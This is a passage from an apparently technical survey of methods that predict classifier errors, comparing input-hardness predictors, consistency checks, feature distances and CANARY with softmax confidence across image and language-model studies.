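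Daftry and colleagues built their hardness predictor for a small drone that flew through a forest with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distance to each object, and its planner used these distances to choose among 78 possible paths. The hardness predictor estimated the share of paths that the system would correctly identify as safe or unsafe. The researchers got the correct answers from a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept continuous stretches of video together so that near-identical frames would not appear in both sets.

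The predictor used one network for single frames and another for the motion between frames. A support vector machine turned their features into a failure score from 0 to 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways or vertically for three seconds to get a better view. Most warnings came from overexposed images, fast rotation and unfamiliar scenes such as open ground. Using this system, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. That distance reflects the combined effect of the warnings and the manoeuvres.

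The confidence baseline was the variance of the depth estimates, averaged over the pixels. The hardness predictor did better, although Daftry and colleagues published the comparison only as curves. The baseline was fairly weak, because uncertainty about depth matters little in parts of the image where the drone will not fly. With one of the two other depth estimators they tested, the baseline was barely better than chance. Their result is therefore good evidence that a hardness predictor can help a robot, but it is not much evidence of how one would compare with MSP on a classifier.

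Wang and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Towards Realistic Predictors*, made that comparison. They trained an image classifier and a hardness predictor, called HP-Net, together. Let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true class of image i, and let sᵢ be HP-Net's hardness score. The classifier and HP-Net minimize, respectively:

$$L_{\text{classifier}} = -\sum_i s_i \log p_i$$

$$L_{\text{HP-Net}} = -\sum_i \left[p_i \log(1-s_i) + (1-p_i)\log s_i\right]$$

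HP-Net's loss is lowest when sᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.2, HP-Net's target for that image is 0.8, and the image counts heavily in the classifier's loss. If that probability rises to 0.9, the target drops to 0.1 and the image counts for little. Wang and Vasconcelos update the two networks in turn because training them at the same time did not converge reliably.

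The target 1 − pᵢ is Smith and colleagues' definition of hardness for a single classifier. HP-Net learns to estimate it without the label. It trains on the classifier's own training images, so it has no held-out errors to learn from. But a probability is more detailed than a record of right and wrong, because two images that the classifier gets right can still have different targets.

Wang and Vasconcelos compared HP-Net with MSP as ways to reject images from ImageNet and MIT67, a collection of indoor scenes in 67 categories with 1,340 test images. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the same VGG16 classifier on the images that each method accepted. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the classifier's top five.

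| Share of training images rejected | MIT67, MSP | MIT67, HP-Net | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, HP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.4 | 75.4 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| 10% | 75.8 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| 15% | 77.2 | 77.9 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| 20% | 81.3 | 81.1 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| 25% | 83.1 | 82.9 | 95.1 | 95.0 |

HP-Net had a clear lead at 5%, but that lead had disappeared on both data sets by 25%. Most of the other differences are small; on MIT67, 0.8 points is only about ten images. MSP is a stronger baseline than those in the drone study, but the ImageNet test puts it at a disadvantage because MSP measures confidence in the top class, not the top five.

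A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two methods may have rejected different shares of the test images, because Wang and Vasconcelos set each threshold to reject a given share of the training images. A method that rejects more can have higher accuracy without being better at finding errors.

A later test was less favourable to judging the input. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) looked for traffic signs that a detection network had missed. Their baseline, modelled on ALERT and the drone system, was an image classifier trained on image regions the detector had rejected. When it caught 80% of the missed signs, 49% of its alarms were right, compared with 90% for their own method, which uses the detector's inner layers. The two methods selected candidate regions differently, which may account for part of the gap.

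Rahman and colleagues also added artificial fog to the test images. The share of the input-based classifier's alarms that were correct fell to 26%, compared with 76.5% for their own method. The training images had no artificial fog, although bad weather is where judging the input is supposed to help most. A hardness predictor can only be expected to recognize a kind of difficulty if it was trained on similar failures.

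### Predicting language-model errors from the input text

Research on language models has revived the idea, partly because a warning before the model answers can save the compute needed to generate the answer. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict errors on figurative language, such as misjudging whether an idiom is literal or figurative in a given sentence. They argue that a model can misread such a sentence and then answer with high confidence, so the warning should come from how the model processes the sentence.

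A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Mi and colleagues computed four quantities from these probabilities as the model read the input:

- **Surprisal** is −log₂ of the probability of the token that actually comes next. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.
- **Entropy** is calculated over the possible next tokens instead of the classes.
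- **Confidence-weighted surprisal** adds a penalty to surprisal when the model's probabilities are far from a distribution that gives the actual token 0.9.
- **Contextual influence** is how much a token helps to predict the one after it. If it raises the next token's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, its influence is 2 bits.

They took the average and maximum of these values over the sentence. A second version added measurements of the difficult phrase, such as whether surprisal falls steadily through an idiom. The data sets mark where these phrases are, but ordinary text does not. Logistic regression or a small neural network then predicted whether the language model would answer wrongly. Unlike ALERT, this method has to run the model on the input, although it does not need an answer.

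Mi and colleagues tested their method with seven language models and five data sets: DICE for idioms, MOH-X and TroFi for metaphors, and PUB 14 and ConMeC for metonymy, as when "Washington" means the US government. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). They compared their method with simpler summaries of the input's token probabilities but not with the model's confidence in its answer, so the study cannot show whether the input is the better signal.

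A detector can also get a high F1 without being able to tell errors from correct answers. If a model is wrong on a share e of inputs, a detector that always predicts an error has a precision of e and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2e/(1 + e). On ConMeC, the smallest Llama model was right only 2.2% of the time, so always predicting an error gives an F1 of 98.9 out of 100. Every baseline in the study also scored 98.9. The table shows the same comparison for DICE, using each model's overall error rate and the best result from each set of features.

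| Language model | Error rate (%) | F1, always predicting an error | F1, best baseline | F1, best new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 46.4 | 22.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9 | 61.0 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.3 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 65.3 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 38.3 | 5.6 | 42.6 |
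| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.3 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |

The new features are far better than the baselines for some of the larger models, but only a little better than always predicting an error. They beat that simple rule by a wide margin only for Llama-3.2-3B, where the baselines do almost as well. On the other four data sets, most of their scores are close to or below the rule's. The features may still be informative, since F1 depends on the threshold and a better threshold could raise it. An AUROC would settle this, but the published tables do not include one.

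### Predicting success from the question alone

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can predict from a question alone if it will answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. After training on a record of its own past successes and failures, Llama3-70B predicted its success with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy after the same kind of training.

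Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little private knowledge of their own ability. Their comparison is less informative than it looks, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model's predictions. The two models may do equally well because neither can learn much from the question, or because accuracy doesn't show differences in how they rank the questions.

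Xiao and colleagues found that the question, the chosen option and the wording of the full response all helped the prediction. When the predictors could see the response, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself. A second model used this way is partly making its own independent attempt at the question.

A warning can also come after the model starts reasoning but before it answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting correctness from a model's internal values 48 tokens into its reasoning. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the figure is imprecise. The method also relies on the model's inner layers. Question difficulty could explain some of the result, and the study examines this possibility with a second set of questions.

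As of 2026, the evidence for predicting errors from the input is strongest where an early warning is useful in itself, as on the drone, or where a system can combine the prediction with the classifier's confidence, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. None of these studies shows that an input-only predictor beats a strong confidence score on the same classifier when both accept the same share of test inputs.

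### Whose weaknesses does a hardness predictor learn?

The main objection to calling these models hardness predictors is that they learn the weaknesses of a particular classifier. If a classifier was trained on few night photographs, its hardness predictor will rate night photographs as hard, even if another classifier handles them easily. The score therefore depends on the classifier as well as the input. The method works with any classifier, and Daftry and colleagues applied theirs to three depth estimators. But the training target is always the recorded performance of a particular system, so a hardness predictor trained for one system may not work for another.

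Wang and Vasconcelos accept this and argue that a hardness predictor should be specific to its classifier, because different images are hard for different classifiers. This is a good reply for fault detection, because the designer needs to know which inputs their particular classifier will get wrong. A general measure of hardness can miss those inputs, as the disagreeing-neighbours measure did for the neural network in Smith and colleagues' study.

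Their experimental evidence for this view is weaker. On MIT67, the VGG16 classifier was 72.3% accurate when HP-Net was a separate network of the same design, but only 67.6% accurate when the two shared layers. Wang and Vasconcelos take this as a sign that classifying an image and judging its hardness are different tasks. But these figures measure classification without rejection, so they do not show how well HP-Net found errors. Training the same layers for two purposes could also have lowered accuracy by itself.

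The alternative is to train a model on a measure of difficulty that does not involve the classifier. Ionescu (2016) trained one on the time people took to find objects in PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. It put about 75% of pairs of photographs in the right order of difficulty, where guessing would give 50%. The model would not need retraining for a new classifier, but some photographs that take a person several seconds may be easy for a classifier, and vice versa.

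Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that some weaknesses are common to many models. A predictor they trained on the records of eight language models predicted correctness better than separate predictors trained on one language model's record each, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. They attribute part of this transfer between models to language models having difficulty with similar tasks. The predictors were also given the responses, so the gain does not come from the questions alone.

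A classifier-specific hardness predictor also needs updating whenever the designer retrains the classifier. Retraining removes some weaknesses and may add others, so the predictor needs a new set of errors to learn from. Its warnings may also be less independent the more closely it follows the classifier. HP-Net learns from the classifier's own probabilities, and if it reproduces them closely enough, it will also reproduce some of their mistakes.

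## The case that hardness repeats what confidence already says

The argument against a separate hardness score is that training already makes classifiers less confident on many hard inputs. If confidence falls on every hard input, the score repeats information already in the softmax output while requiring extra computation or labelled data.

Networks usually train by minimizing −ln p, where p is the probability they give to the true class. Suppose 1,000 training photographs look so alike that the network cannot separate them, and 600 show cats while 400 show dogs. If the network gives "cat" the probability p on all of them, its average loss is

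$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when p = 0.6. At p = 0.99 it would be 1.85, because each of the 400 confident mistakes would add a large loss. Training therefore pushes the MSP on these photographs towards 0.6, which is also the share the network labels correctly. A hardness predictor trained on the same photographs would learn an error rate of 0.4, and one minus the MSP already gives that number.

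The argument is weaker for difficulties that are rare in the training data, since the network has little chance to learn how often it fails on them. Memorization is another obstacle. By the end of training, Gogulapati's network had an average loss of 0.0068 on its training photographs, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.993 for the true class, although some of those photographs are probably ambiguous. But memorization harms fault detection only if it changes the order of the confidence scores.

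A hardness score can differ a lot from a confidence score such as MSP and still be redundant if the part that differs is noise.

### Detectors that read the classifier's output

Even if the output contains all the useful information about hardness, MSP may not capture it. For example, the softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) found that a network for handwritten digits had larger logits on average when it was right than when it was wrong. They trained a small three-layer network, Introspection-Net, to take the logits and output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

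The digit network was 99.65% accurate and so made few natural errors. Aigrain and Detyniecki created more by pasting black squares over test digits and keeping those the network then misclassified. Introspection-Net detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.863 for MSP. For a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.698 and 0.676. The gains were much larger on most types of random noise, unrelated images and deliberately manipulated inputs, but Introspection-Net had trained on examples of every kind in the test, so its results are little evidence of how well it would detect other kinds.

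*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) proposed RED, a detector that corrects the MSP. For each training example, RED records the residual, which is the right confidence (1 if the classifier was correct, 0 if not) minus the MSP. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases, then estimates the residual for a new input, and RED adds this estimate to the MSP. Suppose a classifier has an MSP of 0.9 on a group of similar inputs but gets only 70% of them right. The residuals average −0.2, so RED lowers the score for another such input to about 0.7. If the input resembles nothing in the training data, the estimated residual is close to zero and RED's score stays close to the MSP.

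Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with MSP on the UCI data sets using average precision, which is higher when more of a detector's alarms are right. RED was significantly better on 87 data sets and never significantly worse, with no clear difference on another 35. RED used the raw input features as well as the softmax outputs, and the comparison does not separate their contributions, so the improvement can't be credited to confidence alone.

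On image tasks, every detector received the same logits and no pixels. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, RED had an average precision of 49.9%, MSP 47.1% and Introspection-Net 42.1%. RED's result suggests that the logits contain slightly more information than MSP extracts, but Introspection-Net, also a learned detector, did worse than MSP with the same logits.

Simple confidence has also held up well against other learned detectors. Some classifiers train with an extra output that decides when to abstain. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) says earlier researchers found that these classifiers abstained better when they ignored that output and used MSP. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence beat detectors trained on language models' internal values in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, though the internal values are available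 before the model generates any text. In a neighbouring field, *ESupNNet* (2026) reads logits and targets wrong answers caused by hardware errors in a network's parameters.

### Consistency under small image changes

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh published the most direct test of redundancy. They measured consistency, meaning whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. The six changes were a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, slight blur and JPEG compression.

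Treating consistency as a measure of hardness is an interpretation, since Kalita and Singh do not call it one. The reason is that an image whose predicted label changes after a tiny rotation probably lies near the border between two classes, where many hard inputs are. ALLSH is a precedent, since it is a hardness measure that also relies on an altered copy of the image. But consistency depends on the classifier's outputs, whereas a hardness predictor can estimate an image's hardness without them.

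For K changes, let ŷ and c be the predicted class and MSP for the original image, and let ŷₖ and cₖ be the same quantities after change k. Kalita and Singh define label stability (LS), confidence deviation (CD) and a combined consistency score (CS):

$$\text{LS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k = \hat{y}] \qquad \text{CD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c - c_k| \qquad \text{CS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{LS} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{CD})$$

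If a photograph keeps its label under five of the six changes and its MSP moves by 0.06 on average, its label stability is 0.83 and its consistency score is 0.89. A detector flags photographs with low consistency scores.

### Why a label flip requires a small margin

Kalita and Singh prove that a change can flip the label only if the logit margin is small compared with the change in the logits. Let z be the original logits, z′ the logits after the change, and Δ = z′ − z the displacement. Let γ be the original margin. Suppose the label flips, so that some class j now has a logit at least as large as that of ŷ. Before the change, ŷ led j by at least γ, because j was at best the runner-up. Now it has no lead at all, so j must have gained at least γ on ŷ:

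$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat{y}} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat{y}}|$$

For any numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between them is (a − b)². Applying this to |Δⱼ| and |Δ_ŷ| gives

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_{\hat{y}}^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of the displacement over all the classes.

The photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird has a margin of 1. If blurring changes the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the label flips to dog. The displacement is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1), which has a length of 0.79. Multiplying this length by √2 gives 1.11, which is more than the margin, as the proof requires. If the margin had been 5, a displacement of this length could not have flipped the label.

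The proof also lets a designer rule out most flips without altering a new image. Kalita and Singh run the six changes on a separate set of images, which need no labels, and record √2 times the largest displacement for each image. With 1,000 such images and a 5% risk level, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. The system certifies any new image whose margin is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the separate set, the chance that it is certified and still flips is at most 5%.

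In each of 84 runs, at most 0.3% of images flipped after the system had certified them. The system certified 23.2% of images on average, ranging from 1.2% for one group of networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for another group on STL-10, a similar collection of larger photographs. Networks labelled 98.9% of certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. So for certified images, the margin from a single run of the network already predicts the result of the six extra runs.

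### When consistency cannot improve on the logits

A flip depends on the margin and the displacement. The margin is already in the classifier's output, so any new information must come from the displacement. Kalita and Singh turn this into an exact condition. Let Z be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the displacements are independent of Z once the logits are fixed, then

$$P(Z=1 \mid z, \text{LS}, \text{CD}) = P(Z=1 \mid z)$$

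The consistency scores, label stability and confidence deviation, are functions of the logits and the displacements. If the displacements add no information about correctness once the logits are known, neither can anything computed from them. The best way to rank predictions is by their probability of being correct, and in this case the consistency scores don't change that probability.

For example, a network might produce identical logits for 1,000 photographs and label 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. If blurring flips 20% of each group, the flipped photographs consist of 140 correct predictions and 60 errors. The error rate among them is still 30%, so a flip doesn't help predict errors. If blurring instead flips 10% of the correct predictions and 40% of the errors, the flipped photographs consist of 70 correct predictions and 120 errors. The error rate among them is then 63%, so flips help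 separate errors from correct predictions even though the logits are identical.

The theorem does not show which of these cases is closer to reality, so Kalita and Singh measured the displacements on 84 runs. Since real photographs almost never have identical logits, they divided each run's images into ten groups, each containing images with similar margins, and tested whether displacement separated errors from correct predictions within a group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs, so displacement was no better than guessing. Label stability reached 0.535. The six changes move correct and wrong predictions by about the same amount, and the predictions that flip mostly have small margins.

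### Results on clean images

The full study consists of 201 evaluations of five groups of networks, with three random seeds for each combination of network and data set. The frozen networks keep their ImageNet weights, and only a new final layer is trained. They include convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and transformers, a newer one. Kalita and Singh tested both on CIFAR-10, STL-10, OCTMNIST (retinal scans), and a set of landscape and street scenes. Another 14 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors on clean images.

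| Networks | Runs | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Networks with five final layers | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

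Consistency did worse than MSP in every group. On the frozen convolutional networks the deficit was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. On the fully trained networks it was smaller, at 0.016, but consistency beat MSP in only 3 of 42 runs. The evaluations are not all independent, because the same frozen networks appear in more than one group. For the fully trained networks, the seeds changed the test images and the random noise but not the training.

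A weaker signal can still help if it detects different errors, so Kalita and Singh's results from combining the signals are more important. They fitted a logistic regression on MSP and the logit margin, and adding label stability raised the AUROC by 0.001. Adding confidence deviation as well left the AUROC 0.001 lower than with MSP and the logit margin alone.

Consistency also did no better than the margin at detecting confident mistakes, where a second signal would be most valuable. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the AUROC was 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for consistency and 0.773 for the margin. Each run had only about 15 such errors, so estimates from single runs are imprecise.

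The changes seem to have been strong enough to expose fragile predictions, since JPEG compression alone flipped 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' labels on CIFAR-10. Stronger changes made the consistency score worse. On the fully trained networks, increasing the strength fivefold lowered the AUROC of consistency from 0.903 to 0.755, while that of MSP stayed at 0.920.

Consistency also requires seven runs of the network per image instead of one. Kalita and Singh measured a slowdown of 7.9 to 15.2 times, depending on the network.

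The retinal scans illustrate why a wrong prediction can be stable: a network that has learned not to predict a class is just as unlikely to predict it when the image is slightly blurred. In the training data, 47% of scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. One network recognized just 12% of the drusen scans in a balanced test set, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the training data. The network then recognized only 9% of birds and cats, but their label stability was still 0.82.

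Extra runs helped in one case. For the fully trained networks, averaging predictions over flipped and shifted copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the probabilities, whereas consistency measures only disagreement. But under their condition, averaging cannot beat the best possible score from the original logits. Either MSP falls short of that score, or flips and shifts do move correct and wrong predictions differently. In both cases, a designer can do better than MSP on clean images.

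### Noise and manipulated images

The redundancy condition can fail when the logits themselves are distorted. Kalita and Singh tested the fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. Consistency still scored slightly below MSP overall (0.828 versus 0.835), but on the four kinds of random noise it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

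Noise made the networks overconfident, with an average MSP 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring a noisy photograph removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Blur can therefore distinguish two photographs with the same logits when noise produced the logits of one and a real object produced those of the other. A score based only on blur had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

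To exploit this, a designer needs labelled examples of the damage. Training a fusion of consistency and confidence on the same kind of noise as the test raised AUROC by about 0.13 over confidence alone. Training on other kinds of noise gave a gain of 0.067. Training only on clean images gave 0.009, and training on every type of damage except noise gave 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A fusion could also perform worse than confidence alone on unfamiliar damage, and it lowered AUROC by 0.046 on blurred images.

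Consistency also helped detect images that had been deliberately manipulated to make the network confident in a wrong class. It separated the most lightly manipulated images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while MSP scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the manipulation raises confidence. Kalita and Singh had predicted consistency's advantage over MSP before running the test. They do not claim that consistency protects against a determined attacker, because someone who knows about the check can design images that pass it, although most of those images then fail to change the network's label.

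### Adding feature distance to confidence

Gogulapati tested a different signal in the ShiftGuard study, published in November 2026. Just before its final layer, his network describes each photograph with 512 numbers, called features. He rescaled them and averaged them over correctly labelled photographs of each class to find that class's centre. The distance score is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{512}\lVert u(x) - c_{\hat{y}}\rVert_2^2}$$

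where u(x) contains the rescaled features and c_ŷ is the centre of the predicted class. A large distance means that the photograph is unusual for the class the network gave it, which makes this a label-free relative of the class-centre distances used to measure hardness.

The distance averaged 0.558 for correct predictions and 0.714 for wrong ones, so it does contain information about errors. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine the distance with MSP and entropy, then compared all the scores on the 10,000 test photographs. The last three columns show how many errors remain when the system accepts 50%, 70% or 90% of the photographs.

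| Score | AUROC | AURC | Errors at 50% | Errors at 70% | Errors at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 43 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 43 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 | 157 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 8 | 43 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 | 111 | 286 |

Adding distance to MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC by 0.042. When Gogulapati resampled the test photographs 2,000 times, the 95% interval for this loss was 0.035 to 0.049, so the choice of test photographs does not explain it. With 1,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and a 5% error limit, the three-signal score also accepted fewer test photographs than MSP (80.6% versus 84.8%). With only 250 labelled photographs, no threshold on the three-signal score could guarantee the limit.

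Extra information can make a fused score worse. An ideal fusion would avoid this because it could give distance no weight, but logistic regression chooses its weights to make the predicted error probabilities accurate, not to rank the photographs correctly. Gogulapati had 1,000 photographs for this step, and the classifier got only 76 of them wrong.

His published weights show how the order can go wrong. In the original units, the fused score ranks photographs by

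$$10.34\,\text{MSP} + 9.80\,H + 4.25\,d$$

where H is entropy and a higher total means a more suspect prediction. The positive weight on MSP looks like a mistake, but it only offsets part of the larger effect of entropy. Compare a photograph with an MSP of 0.99 and one with an MSP of 0.9999, and assume that all the remaining probability goes to a single other class. Taken at face value, the first is a hundred times as likely to be an error. The MSP term makes its score 0.10 lower than the other's, and the entropy term makes it 0.54 higher, for a net difference of 0.44. If the second photograph is just 0.103 farther from its class centre, the distance term cancels that difference. The standard deviation of the distance is 0.138, so ordinary variation is enough to reverse the order.

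Most of the accepted photographs have an MSP close to 1, where such reversals are easy. This fits the table, in which the fusion accepts 34 errors instead of 8 at 50% coverage but does nearly as well at 90%. The three-signal score estimated error probabilities almost exactly as accurately as the fusion of MSP and entropy, with mean squared errors of 0.0535 and 0.0533. Gogulapati proposes this explanation but did not test it, for example by fitting a fusion designed for ranking.

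The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears from the AUROCs. Adding a signal that merely repeated confidence should have left the result about the same, but adding distance made it clearly worse. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so the two are far from interchangeable. The part of distance that differs from confidence may be mostly noise. That would agree with *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which found that MSP already encodes how well an image's features separate the classes. But a better way of combining the two, or a distance that allows for correlated features, might have extracted something useful.

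The result also comes from one training run of one architecture on one data set. All the test photographs were clean, so despite its name, ShiftGuard provides no evidence about distribution shift.

### Signals that neither study tested

Defenders of hardness can reply that neither study included a trained hardness predictor. Consistency comes from the classifier's own labels for altered images, and feature distance comes from its last internal layer, so both may reflect its mistakes. A separate model such as HP-Net starts from the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph and might use details that the classifier discards when it reduces them to ten logits. The proof about label flips does not limit such a model, because its score need not depend on the classifier's margin. The two studies provide good evidence that consistency is redundant on clean images and weaker evidence against one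 simple feature distance, but their results do not extend to every hardness signal.

Some evidence suggests that confidence does not track how difficult people find an image. *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) reports no obvious correlation between the confidence of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and human selection frequency, the share of people who agree that an image shows its labelled class.

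A signal that differs from confidence is useful only if the difference helps predict the network's errors, which may not be true of human difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compared human difficulty ratings with population difficulty, defined here as the share of language models that failed each problem. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.54 on two collections of competition mathematics problems. Some problems are hard for both people and models, but a detector trained on human difficulty would flag many inputs that models handle well.

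## The case that hardness helps where confidence is misled

The middle view is that confidence is enough on familiar data, but a second signal helps where a classifier is confidently wrong. This would explain why Kalita and Singh found consistency redundant on clean images and useful on noisy or manipulated ones. It is also compatible with Gogulapati's negative result for feature distance, which was tested only on clean photographs. The view holds only if some inputs are riskier than others at the same confidence and a running system can identify them.

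### Atypical inputs

An input unlike the training data is an obvious candidate. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

where P(x|y) is the probability density of x among inputs of class y. An input is atypical if it is improbable for every class. Nobody knows these densities for photographs, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimated them by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class in the network's last internal layer.

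Atypicality distinguishes between inputs that get similar confidence. An ordinary photograph of a golden retriever and a photograph of a toy hog can both get a high-confidence label, but the training data contains many similar retrievers and no similar hogs. Likewise, low confidence may mean that a picture fits two classes, such as "hog" and "comic book", or that the training data contains nothing like it, as with an origami hog.

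Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and atypicality, then compared average confidence with accuracy in each group. At similar confidence, the network was less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs. They also prove that average overconfidence rises with atypicality in a simple logistic regression model with normally distributed data, and that the effect is stronger with fewer training examples.

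The middle view depends on this pattern, but atypicality is only one cause of hardness. A small dog that looks like a cat may be typical of both classes and still be hard to label. A difference in average accuracy also does not show how much using atypicality would improve a fault detector.

### What a single confidence score leaves out

Shin and Kim measured that gain with CANARY, a detector they published in October 2026. Their argument for it begins with how much information MSP discards. ViT-B/16, an image transformer, describes each photograph with 768 features, and MSP reduces them to one number. For any photograph, MSP changes fastest along a single direction in this feature space. A small step in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it leaves MSP almost unchanged.

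Suppose a network has only two features, u and v, and two classes with logits u and −u. If v is close to 0 for nearly all correctly classified training photographs, a value of 50 is a reason for suspicion. But v doesn't affect MSP, which is 0.88 for every photograph with u = 1.

The figure of 767 makes the argument look stronger than it is, because any smooth score that produces one number, including CANARY's own, has the same local insensitivity. Shin and Kim point out that ViT-B/16 has 1,000 logits, enough to preserve all 768 features, so information missing from MSP may still be present in the logits. They claim only that a useful second signal must vary in directions in which MSP does not. Experiments have to show which of those directions help predict errors.

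### How CANARY works

CANARY leaves the classifier unchanged and adds four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions along which the features of correctly classified training photographs vary most, using principal component analysis, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. In what remains, measure the distance from the new photograph to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training photographs of the predicted class.
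3. Convert the distance and the MSP to percentiles, using correctly classified validation photographs as the reference.
4. Combine the two percentiles into one score.

If φ(x) is the feature vector, μ its average over the training photographs and V the matrix of the 512 main directions, the first step computes the residual

$$r(x) = (I - VV^{\top})(\phi(x) - \mu)$$

The final score is

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

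Here s_m is the share of reference photographs whose MSP is no higher than the new one's, and s_r is the share whose distance is greater. A high S means the prediction is more likely to be right. Shin and Kim choose the weight w on clean validation images to maximize AUROC and keep it fixed when the data change.

For example, suppose photograph A has an s_m of 0.8 but an s_r of 0.02, because it is farther from its predicted class than 98% of the reference photographs. Photograph B has an s_m of 0.7 and a typical s_r of 0.5. MSP alone ranks A as the safer prediction. With w = 0.95, A scores −0.41 and B scores −0.37, so CANARY ranks B as safer.

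The distance measures how atypical a photograph is for its predicted class, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure atypicality against whichever class fits best. Neither is a complete measure of hardness. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error when the photograph looks typical of the wrong class.

### What remains after fusion

Shin and Kim arrived at this design by varying three choices separately: which feature directions to keep, how to measure distance, and whether to compare a photograph with its predicted class or with the whole training set. When a distance score was used alone on ViT-B/16, the comparison group mattered most. Using the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The choice of directions made a difference of 2.1 points, and the choice of distance measure made a difference of 1.5.

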